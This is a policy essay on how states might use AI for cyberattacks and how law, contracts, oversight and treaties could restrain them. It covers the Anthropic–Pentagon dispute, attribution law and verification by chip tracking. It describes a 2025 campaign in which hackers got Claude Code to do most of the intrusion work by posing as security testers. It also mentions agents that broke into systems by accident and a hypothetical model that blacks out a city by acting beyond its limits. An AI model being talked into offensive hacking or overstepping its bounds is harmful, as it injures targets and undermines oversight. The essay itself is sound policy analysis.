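The treaty text that Nayak and colleagues propose is more lenient. A state would not be responsible if its system had passed the control threshold and the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. A careful agency could use this defence in the heatwave case, leaving the city to bear its own losses. Existing law is stricter about people, since a state is generally responsible for a soldier on duty who exceeds his orders. There seems to be little reason to treat a model more favourably.

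The neighbour can't see the instruction about the heatwave. It knows only that its grid has failed and that the intruder came from the agency's country. If the agency learns what has happened and lets the model continue, the blackout becomes deliberate from then on. If it stops the model and quickly hands over the records, it may prevent retaliation, but it would also reveal what else its spies had been doing in the neighbour's networks.

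## When the user is a government: exemptions and contract limits

Most AI laws exempt military and national security work. An intelligence agency that used a model to black out a city in a neighbouring country would therefore probably not break its own country's AI law, though it might breach international law. The other limits on the agency's use of the model come from its contract with the developer and from domestic oversight.

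### What the exemptions cover

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that an organisation sells or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the system's purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. If the police later use an army's system to investigate burglaries, the Act applies to that use. A developer that supplies a general-purpose model to an army and also sells it to the public still has its usual duties, such as assessing systemic risks.

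In the United States, the July version of the FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk, according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. California's SB 53 has a similar exclusion. Suppose US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, could use a model to open a dam in another country. Under the FRONTIER Act, if the operation was lawful, the developer would not have to assess that risk and the Commerce Secretary could not issue an emergency order over it. The same attack by Russia would count as a catastrophic risk. An unlawful federal attack would count too, but the government's own lawyers usually decide beforehand whether an operation is lawful.

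The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in 2024, lets countries exempt activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence.

The official reasons for these exemptions mostly concern who has the authority to make such rules. The EU's treaties leave national security to each member country, and the AI Act's recitals call international law the more suitable framework for military AI. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work. US states can't regulate the federal government's military operations. These are good reasons for the EU or a US state not to write such rules, but they don't prevent a national parliament from doing so.

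Governments also worry about secrecy, because an army that published its models' weaknesses would help its enemies. That is a reason to send the reports only to people with security clearances, but the exemptions mostly require no report at all.

### What Anthropic refused

A contract can forbid uses that the law allows. The best-documented example is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the facts both sides agree on.

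American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Their usage policy was looser than the public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was an unusually strict supplier, but officers who used Claude to help shut down a foreign power grid would probably not have broken either rule.

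In autumn 2025, the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

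Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

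| Measure against Anthropic | Result in court |
| --- | --- |
| President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology | California court blocked it |
| Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it | California court blocked it |
| Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under a procurement law from 2010 | California court struck it down |
| He designated it again under a broader law from 2018 | Washington appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

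The department also gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Why the courts disagreed

The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. In August, Judge Rita Lin found no sign that Anthropic would do that. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They argued that the government could no longer trust the company, partly because of its criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, but noted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

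A month later, the appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the government on the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read that law to cover manipulation of a product by "any person", whatever their motive. It also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law covered deceptive, subversive acts and did not apply to a contractor that openly enforced its own restrictions.

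The courts also emphasised different facts about Anthropic's control over Claude. Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that the company can't alter or shut down a model once the department has it. The appeals court replied that the department will need new versions, which Anthropic trains. Both points are right, but every developer trains its own new versions, so the majority's reasoning could apply to any supplier that insists on a limit.

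Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, called the supply chain label "legally dubious" in June, before either final ruling. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the appeals court for relying on a dictionary rather than Congress's own description of the threats it had in mind.

On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that the court would grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. Those cases give his prediction some support,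 but three is a small sample.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI said publicly that the agreement allows all lawful purposes but rules out using its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The published wording on weapons applies where law or department policy already requires human control. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so a later government could not loosen the limits by changing the rules. It also planned to keep the models on cloud servers, with its own safeguards and security-cleared staff.

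The two companies therefore named similar uses but drew the limits differently. Anthropic wanted its two prohibitions to apply even where the law permits the use. OpenAI's wording on weapons mostly holds the department to existing rules, although OpenAI would have more technical control over its model than Anthropic had over the one it handed over. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day Anthropic lost the department's business, and outsiders can't tell from published excerpts whether he was right. Because Hegseth's January order covers every AI contract, later suppliers have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" term too.

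### Who should decide

Supporters of the department say elected governments should decide how to fight wars. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, objects to a supplier holding a "private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board, and the company doesn't see the intelligence behind an operation. Michael also says Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either restriction. No commander would want to depend on that call. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court shared this concern, fearing that overly constrained models could fail during important operations.

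According to Fox News, a Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons without human involvement. If that is true, accepting Anthropic's two limits would have changed little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about whether a supplier may set limits at all.

Defenders of contract limits reply that companies refuse business all the time. Amodei agreed that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The accountability argument is strong against a company that approves operations one by one, but weaker against a fixed limit that the department can read before it signs.

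A promise to obey the law also protects people only as well as the law does. American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Until recently, the number of people available to read such data limited its use. Suppose an agency holds a file on each of 300 million people, and an analyst needs five minutes to read one:

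300 million × 5 minutes = 25 million hours

Reviewing 300 million files would take 12,500 analysts a year. At one cent a file, a model could do it for $3 million. This could become practical without any change in the law, which was Amodei's point about surveillance.

The same problem affects attacks on other countries. Governments disagree about when an intrusion breaches sovereignty and when causing a blackout counts as a use of force, so under an "all lawful uses" term the department's own lawyers would decide the unclear cases.

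### Whether a contract can work as a ban

Anthropic had no way to enforce its restrictions on the department. It could not see what officials asked Claude to do, and the monitoring software on the government version recorded risk scores that the company could not read. Anthropic would have learned of a violation only from a leak or from the government itself.

A government that dislikes a term can also switch to another supplier. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department had nearly completed its move. That was about seven months after the break, so Anthropic's refusal caused a delay at most. The refusal would matter more if every leading developer insisted on the same limit. Employees of OpenAI and Google showed some support for this by filing a brief backing Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights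 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But the department could still run an open-weight model on its own computers, and companies that agreed to refuse together might break antitrust law.

Compelling a supplier would be harder than replacing it. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', but it is much less clear whether the government can use the Act to make a company rewrite its terms or retrain a model. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic but did not, so no court has ruled on the question. Lin pointed out that the threat fitted poorly with the designation of Anthropic as a danger to national security, since it implied that the company was essential to that security.

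The government can also make refusal expensive. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and officials have other ways to hurt a supplier, such as the Commerce Department's export control letter in June. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. A smaller company might not survive the label, so it would probably accept the demands.

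A contract term is therefore a poor substitute for a law, and it doesn't restrict a government that trains its own models. Here it was useful mainly because the department had to argue openly for a power it said it did not intend to use. Congress could write the two limits into a statute that would bind the department whichever model it bought.

### Telling the legislature

Legislators can't oversee an operation they don't know about. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous cyber systems. The rule would cover systems that can act without a person approving each step, when they are used in offensive operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects,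 and confirm that officials had weighed the expected civilian harm and established who authorised and commanded the operation. The oversight body could then question the people who did the review in a closed session, since a false account is harder to maintain under questioning than on paper.

A comparison of oversight bodies in six democracies found that at most one could legally receive such a notice today. Several of the laws that let legislators see secrets also bar them from examining current operations.

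| Country | Main obstacle to notice of a current operation |
| --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister must agree that the operation is no longer under way |
| United States | None for covert action by intelligence agencies; military cyber operations follow other rules |
| Germany | The committee oversees the intelligence services but not the military's cyber forces |
| France | The law excludes current operations and the instructions behind them |
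| Australia | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |
| India | The defence committee has no right to classified briefings |

Malik and colleagues did this scoring themselves, then had three copies of a language model repeat it. The copies' scores exactly matched only 53% of the originals, but all three scored only the American committees as able to receive the notice.

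American law on military cyber operations already comes fairly close to the proposal. The Defense Department must brief the defence committees every quarter. It must also notify them in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation, a duty that Malik and colleagues leave out. The main difference is that the 48 hours run from the operation, while the proposal's deadline runs from its authorisation. If Cyber Command authorised a sensitive attack by AI agents on 2 January and carried it out on 2 March, the present rule would require notice by 4 March. Under the proposal, a committee would know by 5 January, while there was still time to object.

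Canada offers a partial model for the other countries. Its minister can block a committee of parliamentarians from reviewing a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee at the start. This seems a reasonable compromise because someone outside the executive would hold a record.

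The proposal has two weaknesses as a check on attacks. An operation can be over in an hour, so notice after three days may come too late to influence it, and the committee would have no power to stop it anyway. The proposal also exempts purely defensive tools, and a government could describe breaking into a foreign network as defence on the grounds that hackers were using that network.

### Weapons reviews and inspectors general

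Lawyers can examine a system before anyone uses it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries to check whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policies. According to Malik and colleagues, no country has publicly disclosed such a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

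These reviews suit missiles better than general-purpose AI models. A missile has one purpose and changes little over the years, while the same model can write press releases or malware, and its developer may replace it within months. Reviewers would have to assess the model together with its tools, permissions and task, and repeat the assessment when any of them changed. The US directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires senior officials to approve some systems but excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent that hacks a power grid.

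After approval, an inspector general, who audits and investigates a government department from within, could check the department's records of its requests to a model against the law and the contract, which Anthropic could not do. A contract or statute could require the inspector general to do this every year and report the results to Congress.

But inspectors general are not fully independent. The US defense secretary can stop an investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told. President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

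### China's guidelines

China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, translated by CSET, encourages central and local government offices to use large models for paperwork, answering the public's questions and predicting natural disasters. It warns offices against adopting models carelessly and urges lower levels of government to use the same systems as the levels above them.

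That gives the central government more control over which models officials use and could prevent some waste and security failures, but it does little to limit what officials use the models for. The guidance recommends using AI to make surveillance more effective, whereas Anthropic lost its Pentagon business partly for refusing to support mass surveillance of Americans. The guidance describes itself as a basic reference for government departments and covers civilian administration, not military hacking. Malik and colleagues found no Chinese institution with a mandate like that of the British or American oversight committees, so a Chinese agency planning a cyberattack would have no independent legislative body to notify.

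## Enforcing a ban against states

When a government's own legislature can't restrain it, other governments may still hold it to account. No world police force enforces international law, so the attacked state must do most of the enforcement itself. It must detect the operation, identify the operators, link them to a government, show that they broke a rule, and respond.

A failure at any step usually ends the case. Suppose a victim has an 80% chance of detecting an operation, a 70% chance of then identifying the operators, a 60% chance of linking them to a state, and a 50% chance of responding strongly enough to matter. Even if everyone agrees that the operation was unlawful, the chance of success is:

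80% × 70% × 60% × 50% ≈ 17%

These figures are invented, but the response seems to be a weak step in practice too. Nayak and colleagues examined eleven state operations and found that technical attribution was comparatively strong, while legal consequences and compensation were almost absent. Their sample contains only operations already attributed to a state, so it can't show how many attackers go unidentified.

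### Hackers who work for a state

The main rules on attribution are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as customary law.

Under Article 4, whatever a state organ does is the state's act. If the hackers belong to an army unit or an intelligence service, the victim doesn't have to prove who ordered the operation. Under Article 8, the conduct of private hackers counts as the state's if they act on its instructions, or under its direction or control.

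Control is hard to prove. In the Nicaragua case of 1986, the ICJ also found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because nobody had shown that American officials had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In the Tadić case of 1999, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked whether a state had helped to organise or plan an armed group's activities in general, a looser test called "overall control". The commentary on the 2001 articles follows the stricter test, as Nayak and colleagues point out, and the ICJ confirmed that test in 2007.

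Suppose a ministry pays a hacking firm a monthly fee, supplies some of its tools and tells it which industries the ministry is interested in. The firm chooses the companies and breaks in. The ministry probably doesn't have effective control of any one break-in, so the state is not responsible for it under Article 8. But if an official orders the firm to enter a particular company's network, the state is responsible because it gave the instruction.

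"State-sponsored", the usual phrase in threat reports, is not a legal category. It can describe an intelligence officer, a contractor following government orders or a gang that the police leave alone, and the state is clearly responsible only for the first two. A government can also become responsible afterwards by endorsing what private people did, as Iran did after students seized the American embassy in 1979, but quietly buying files that hackers had stolen would probably not be enough.

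Using AI doesn't change these rules, but a contractor's agents might do more than the state wanted. If a state hires a firm to copy one ministry's files and the firm's agents also disable a hospital on the same network, the legal question is whether the damage was incidental to the job or clearly went beyond it.

No rule sets a single standard of proof. A government that publicly accuses another doesn't have to publish its evidence, although the UN's experts said in 2015 that states should substantiate such accusations. Courts require stronger proof. The International Court of Justice accepts circumstantial evidence when the proof lies in another state's territory, but only if it leaves no room for reasonable doubt.

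### Due diligence as a fallback

A victim that can't prove control may be able to show that the other state knew about the attack and did nothing. In the classic case, Corfu Channel, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and 44 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the ICJ held Albania responsible in 1949 because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. Albania took more than 40 years to settle the compensation.

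For an AI attack, the victim would have to show that the operation used the other state's territory, that it violated the victim's rights, that the government knew, and that the government could reasonably have stopped it. The duty is to make an effort, so a government that tries and fails has complied. The victim can make sure the government knows by sending it the addresses of the attacking servers. If the servers are still attacking a week later, the government can't claim it didn't know.

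This approach works better against private gangs and runaway AI agents than against spies, because a government that is secretly running an operation will promise to investigate it. Britain and the United States also deny that the duty binds states in cyberspace, which makes it awkward for them to invoke it against China. Because the duty covers only acts that violate another state's rights, it may not cover espionage.

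### The campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September that year. Hackers built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

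It estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it, then a person spent two to ten minutes checking the result and approving the attack. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

| Step | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Detect | Anthropic's monitoring caught the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack |
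| Identify | Anthropic gave the group a label, GTG-1002, and published no names |
| Link to a state | Anthropic said with "high confidence" that China sponsored the group |
| Establish a breach | Espionage, which is not clearly unlawful |
| Respond | Account bans, warnings to victims and a congressional hearing |

Detection went fairly well. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told the U.S. House of Representatives in December that one of the company's automated systems had triggered a human investigation. Over the next ten days, Anthropic closed accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It also sent technical details to other AI developers. A developer whose model is used in an attack can read the attackers' instructions, evidence that victims and intelligence agencies rarely get.

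There is much less public evidence of who the hackers were. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) points out that the report did not name the targets or explain how Anthropic had identified the hackers. Graham's written testimony cited technical evidence for the link to the Chinese Communist Party. The hackers' tools offer outsiders few clues, because most were open-source programs that anyone can download.

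Even if Anthropic is right, the legal link to China is uncertain. Just Security describes many of China's state-affiliated hacking groups as businesses that break into a wide range of organisations and sell what they find to government and commercial customers. In its view, this campaign fits that pattern. If the group chose its own targets and found a buyer later, it was probably not acting on China's instructions. If it was instead a unit of the Ministry of State Security, Article 4 would attribute its conduct to China.

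It would then be hard to say which rule China had broken. States that treat any unauthorised entry as a breach of sovereignty could call the break-ins at government agencies unlawful, but Canada would do so only if they caused significant harm. A ban on secretly entering hospitals, water suppliers, power grids and vote-counting systems would not have covered the kinds of target Anthropic listed.

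China rejected the accusation the next day. At a briefing, Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the details, called such accusations groundless and said China opposes hacking, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025*. The lack of published evidence made the denial easier, though Beijing would presumably have denied a well-documented charge too.

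The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive on 26 November to testify. In its letter, the committee treated the campaign's link to China as established but relied on Anthropic's report and press coverage of it. No government appears to have published an independent attribution, and there is no public sign of charges, sanctions or a complaint to the Security Council over the campaign.

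Shortly before the hearing, President Trump loosened American chip restrictions by agreeing to let Nvidia sell more advanced AI chips to China. Rep. Shri Thanedar, a Democrat, called this "extremely shocking" in his opening statement. The decision had commercial and diplomatic reasons unrelated to the campaign, but the United States evidently did not use chip restrictions to punish China for it.

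### What a wronged state can do

| Response | What it does | Weakness against a major power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public attribution | Warns other targets and embarrasses the attacker | The attacker denies it and makes its own accusations |
| Indictments | Name individuals and restrict their travel | The attacker won't hand over its own officers |
| Sanctions | Freeze assets and block business | The attacker can retaliate, and its hackers may own little abroad |
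| Countermeasures | Suspend a legal duty owed to the attacker | They require a proven breach and risk escalation |
| Export controls | Restrict chips and other technology | The attacker can smuggle, rent or make its own |
| Security Council | Can order binding measures | Five countries have a veto |

Governments have tried most of these measures against China, usually several at once. In 2025, agencies from several countries, including Spain, jointly accused Chinese state-sponsored hackers of targeting networks around the world since at least 2021. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that it opposed "spreading disinformation out of political agenda" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the US Ganging up with Allies*, 2025). A joint accusation is harder to dismiss than one from a single rival, and much harder than one from a private company.

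In September 2026, three American agencies accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai of copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to La Nación's *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). The agencies carefully claimed only awareness, which might support a due diligence complaint but falls well short of instructions or control. China again called the accusations unfounded.

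The United States charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking in March 2025. China's foreign ministry responded by calling the United States the world's largest "empire of hackers", according to *China rejects US hacking accusation, calls out hypocrisy* (Wang, 2025). The state newspaper article also reported that Chinese agencies had published two cases of American intelligence attacks on Chinese companies. Such charges rarely lead to a trial, but Belgium extradited Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, to the United States in 2018, and an American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aviation secrets.

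Pressure has sometimes changed a major power's behavior, at least for a while. In September 2015, under threat of American sanctions, Xi Jinping agreed with President Obama that neither government would steal trade secrets to help its own companies. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese intrusions around that time, although the decline had started earlier. By 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken the agreement.

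Countermeasures are the main form of self-help that international law allows. A wronged state may take action against the wrongdoer that would otherwise be unlawful, such as disabling the servers behind an attack or suspending a trade commitment. It must aim to make the wrongdoer stop or pay compensation, not to punish it. The response must be proportionate and reversible where possible, must not involve force, and must end when the wrongdoer complies. The wronged state should normally ask the wrongdoer to stop first, although Britain and the United States want exceptions for secret cyber operations.

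Acting on a weak attribution is dangerous because a state that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law itself. If espionage like the 2025 campaign breaks no rule, its victims have no right to take countermeasures. They may respond only with acts that are lawful anyway, such as expelling diplomats, or with spying of their own. Small countries can also do little to China or the United States alone. Estonia has argued that friendly states may take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France has disagreed.

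Export controls hurt China more, because it still depends heavily on foreign chips. But they work best as a standing policy and are hard to use as a penalty for one attack. The United States tightened them in November 2026, just before a summit at which it also wanted China's cooperation. Each round of controls also gives China another reason to build up its own chip supply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were building up their own supply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

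The Security Council can't act against its permanent members, which include China, Russia and the United States. After the ICJ ruled against the United States in the Nicaragua case, Nicaragua asked the Council to call for compliance, and the United States vetoed the resolution. It had already withdrawn its general consent to be sued in the court. The People's Republic of China has never given such consent.

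### What a treaty would add

A treaty could define the forbidden acts in advance, which would remove the dispute over espionage and sovereignty for the systems it lists. It could require an accused state to respond within days and preserve the relevant records. It could also set up a technical body to examine the evidence, so that a victim would not have to rely on an American company's word against China's.

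The ban on chemical weapons shows how far enforcement against a state can go. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors oversaw the destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes of chemicals it declared. Its air force then used chemical weapons again. In 2020 the convention's investigators made a credible, formal finding that the air force was responsible, but Russia protected Syria from punishment in the Security Council.

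Malicious use of AI would be even harder to detect than a chemical attack, which leaves bodies and residues, because successful spying goes unnoticed. Most proposals for checking compliance therefore focus on the hardware. Governments could declare every data centre above a certain size and let inspectors visit. Satellite images and electricity records would help find undeclared ones.

Chip tracking would support these declarations. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so a register could record each chip's serial number and owner from the factory onwards. A chip could also help show where it is by replying to a signal from a trusted server. If the reply arrives within two thousandths of a second of the signal being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server, because nothing travels faster than light.

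Inspectors would want to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. They could ask for records of a training run, rerun a small sample of the steps on their own equipment and check that the results match. This would require access to some of the training data and intermediate weights, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The United States would have to let Chinese inspectors, or people China trusts, into data centres that it has tried hard to protect from Chinese spies.

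### Why training is easier to watch than use

Limits on training are easier to check because a large run needs a lot of equipment running for a long time. At the chip speed assumed earlier (4 × 10^14 useful operations a second), a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips use 48 megawatts, roughly as much as 40,000 American homes. They also need very fast connections to one another. A government could hide such a site among ordinary data centres, but it would still need a large building and a large power supply.

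Now suppose an intelligence service has a finished model with 500 billion parameters and uses it for a hacking campaign in which the model reads and writes 10 billion tokens. At two operations per parameter for each token, the campaign takes:

2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^10 = 10^22 operations

This is a ten-thousandth of the training run. A single server with eight of the same chips could do it in about 36 days. Models use chips less efficiently when they generate text, so the service might need several servers, but these would still fit in an office. The servers could do ordinary work until the day of the attack, and an inspector would see the same hardware and model that a bank might use.

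Training limits have gaps too. If 3% of a million chips went missing from a register, those 30,000 could finish the run above in about 96 days. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, and better algorithms let them train an equally dangerous model with less computation. Above all, a limit on new models does not affect existing ones, which are already good enough to break into companies. A treaty on training could slow the growth of states' abilities and give everyone more warning, but it could not reveal whether a state was using the abilities it already had.

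The register would also be incomplete from the start. According to a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026), most of China's AI computing power comes from American chips that Chinese companies have smuggled or rent remotely. China would have to admit to the smuggled chips to declare them.

### Hotlines and the talks of 2026

The United States and China have started by arranging a way to talk during an incident, which is much easier than enforcing a ban. They held their first AI dialogue of 2026 during trade talks in September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work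 on military crisis communications.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, calls it artificial intelligence throughout its version, *Urgent* (2026). This trivial difference doesn't suggest close agreement on wording. According to both accounts, another round of the dialogue was to take place by the end of November, but it is unclear whether it did.

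A hotline would be most useful for accidents. If agents that an American developer was testing broke into a Chinese power company, as agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a quick call and a copy of the records might prevent retaliation. But a hotline can't verify what a government says, and a guilty one can use it to lie. It also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart.

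Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In a television interview quoted by AsiaOne, he first referred to "any military decisions" and then only to "major" actions and operations. The narrower version would leave out most hacking. Even the broader one might have permitted the 2025 campaign, because a person approved each important step.

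At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The United Nations is further from a binding ban. Its new permanent forum on cyber security, which succeeds the working group that ended in 2025, decides by consensus, so one large country can block a proposal. Its talks on military AI were still informal in mid-2026. A treaty between the United States and China would leave out Russia, Iran and North Korea, but two countries can agree on inspections more easily than the UN's 193 members can.

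### Whether to negotiate now

Some international lawyers want binding rules soon. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, argue that warnings from technology companies' own leaders demand urgent international legal efforts. Nayak and colleagues argue more specifically that an AI attack by a state can escape both laws on AI platforms, which mostly exclude governments, and the law of armed conflict, which binds governments but has no forum that can enforce it. They admit that their treaty text lacks a standard for attribution, and point out that countries could adopt their proposals individually without waiting for a treaty.

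A binding rule can matter even when nobody can force a state to obey it. Government lawyers advise against operations that are plainly illegal, allies find it easier to impose sanctions together, and a clear breach gives the victim state a right to take countermeasures. This argument is stronger for states whose lawyers can stop an operation.

Sceptics reply that a ban nobody can verify restrains only states that would have behaved well anyway. If the United States withdrew from Chinese power grids and China only pretended to withdraw from American ones, the treaty would make the United States less safe. This is a serious objection to a ban on secret access, because the 2025 campaign suggests that outsiders will often discover such access late or by luck. It is a weaker objection to a ban on attacks that cause blackouts or deaths, because the victim at least knows that something has happened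 and has a strong reason to investigate.

A third group wants the United States to extend its lead before it negotiates. As Mahmood describes the view, American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead, and some policymakers want a lead of up to two years. They would close the gaps in export controls so that China accepts a deal before its position worsens. He adds that past agreements between the superpowers either set equal limits for rivals of similar strength or came after one side concluded that it could not win.

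That history gives the strategy limited support. If agreements usually come at parity, a longer American lead could make one less likely, because China would see the offer as an attempt to freeze its disadvantage. There are exceptions, such as Japan's agreement in 1922 to limit its battleships to three-fifths of the American or British tonnage, though it abandoned the arrangement in the 1930s. Waiting two years is also risky when models are improving this fast and have already broken into companies by accident.

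In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts proposed more modest safeguards modelled on nuclear diplomacy. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) reports that the proposals came out of unofficial talks meant to inform government policy. The safeguards would bar AI systems from deciding on their own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a military hotline for AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control".

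Jiang worries mainly that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. A shared definition of human control would help because two governments can both promise it while one requires approval of every action and the other only a signature at the start. The proposals build on a 2024 statement by Presidents Xi and Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

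These safeguards are more likely to work than a general ban because they mostly require each side to avoid something it already fears. Neither government gains from an accidental attack on nuclear command systems, so both have a reason to comply even though the reported proposals don't include inspections. But protecting energy, finance and healthcare could require a government to give up secret access to a rival's power grid, and nobody yet knows how to check that it has.
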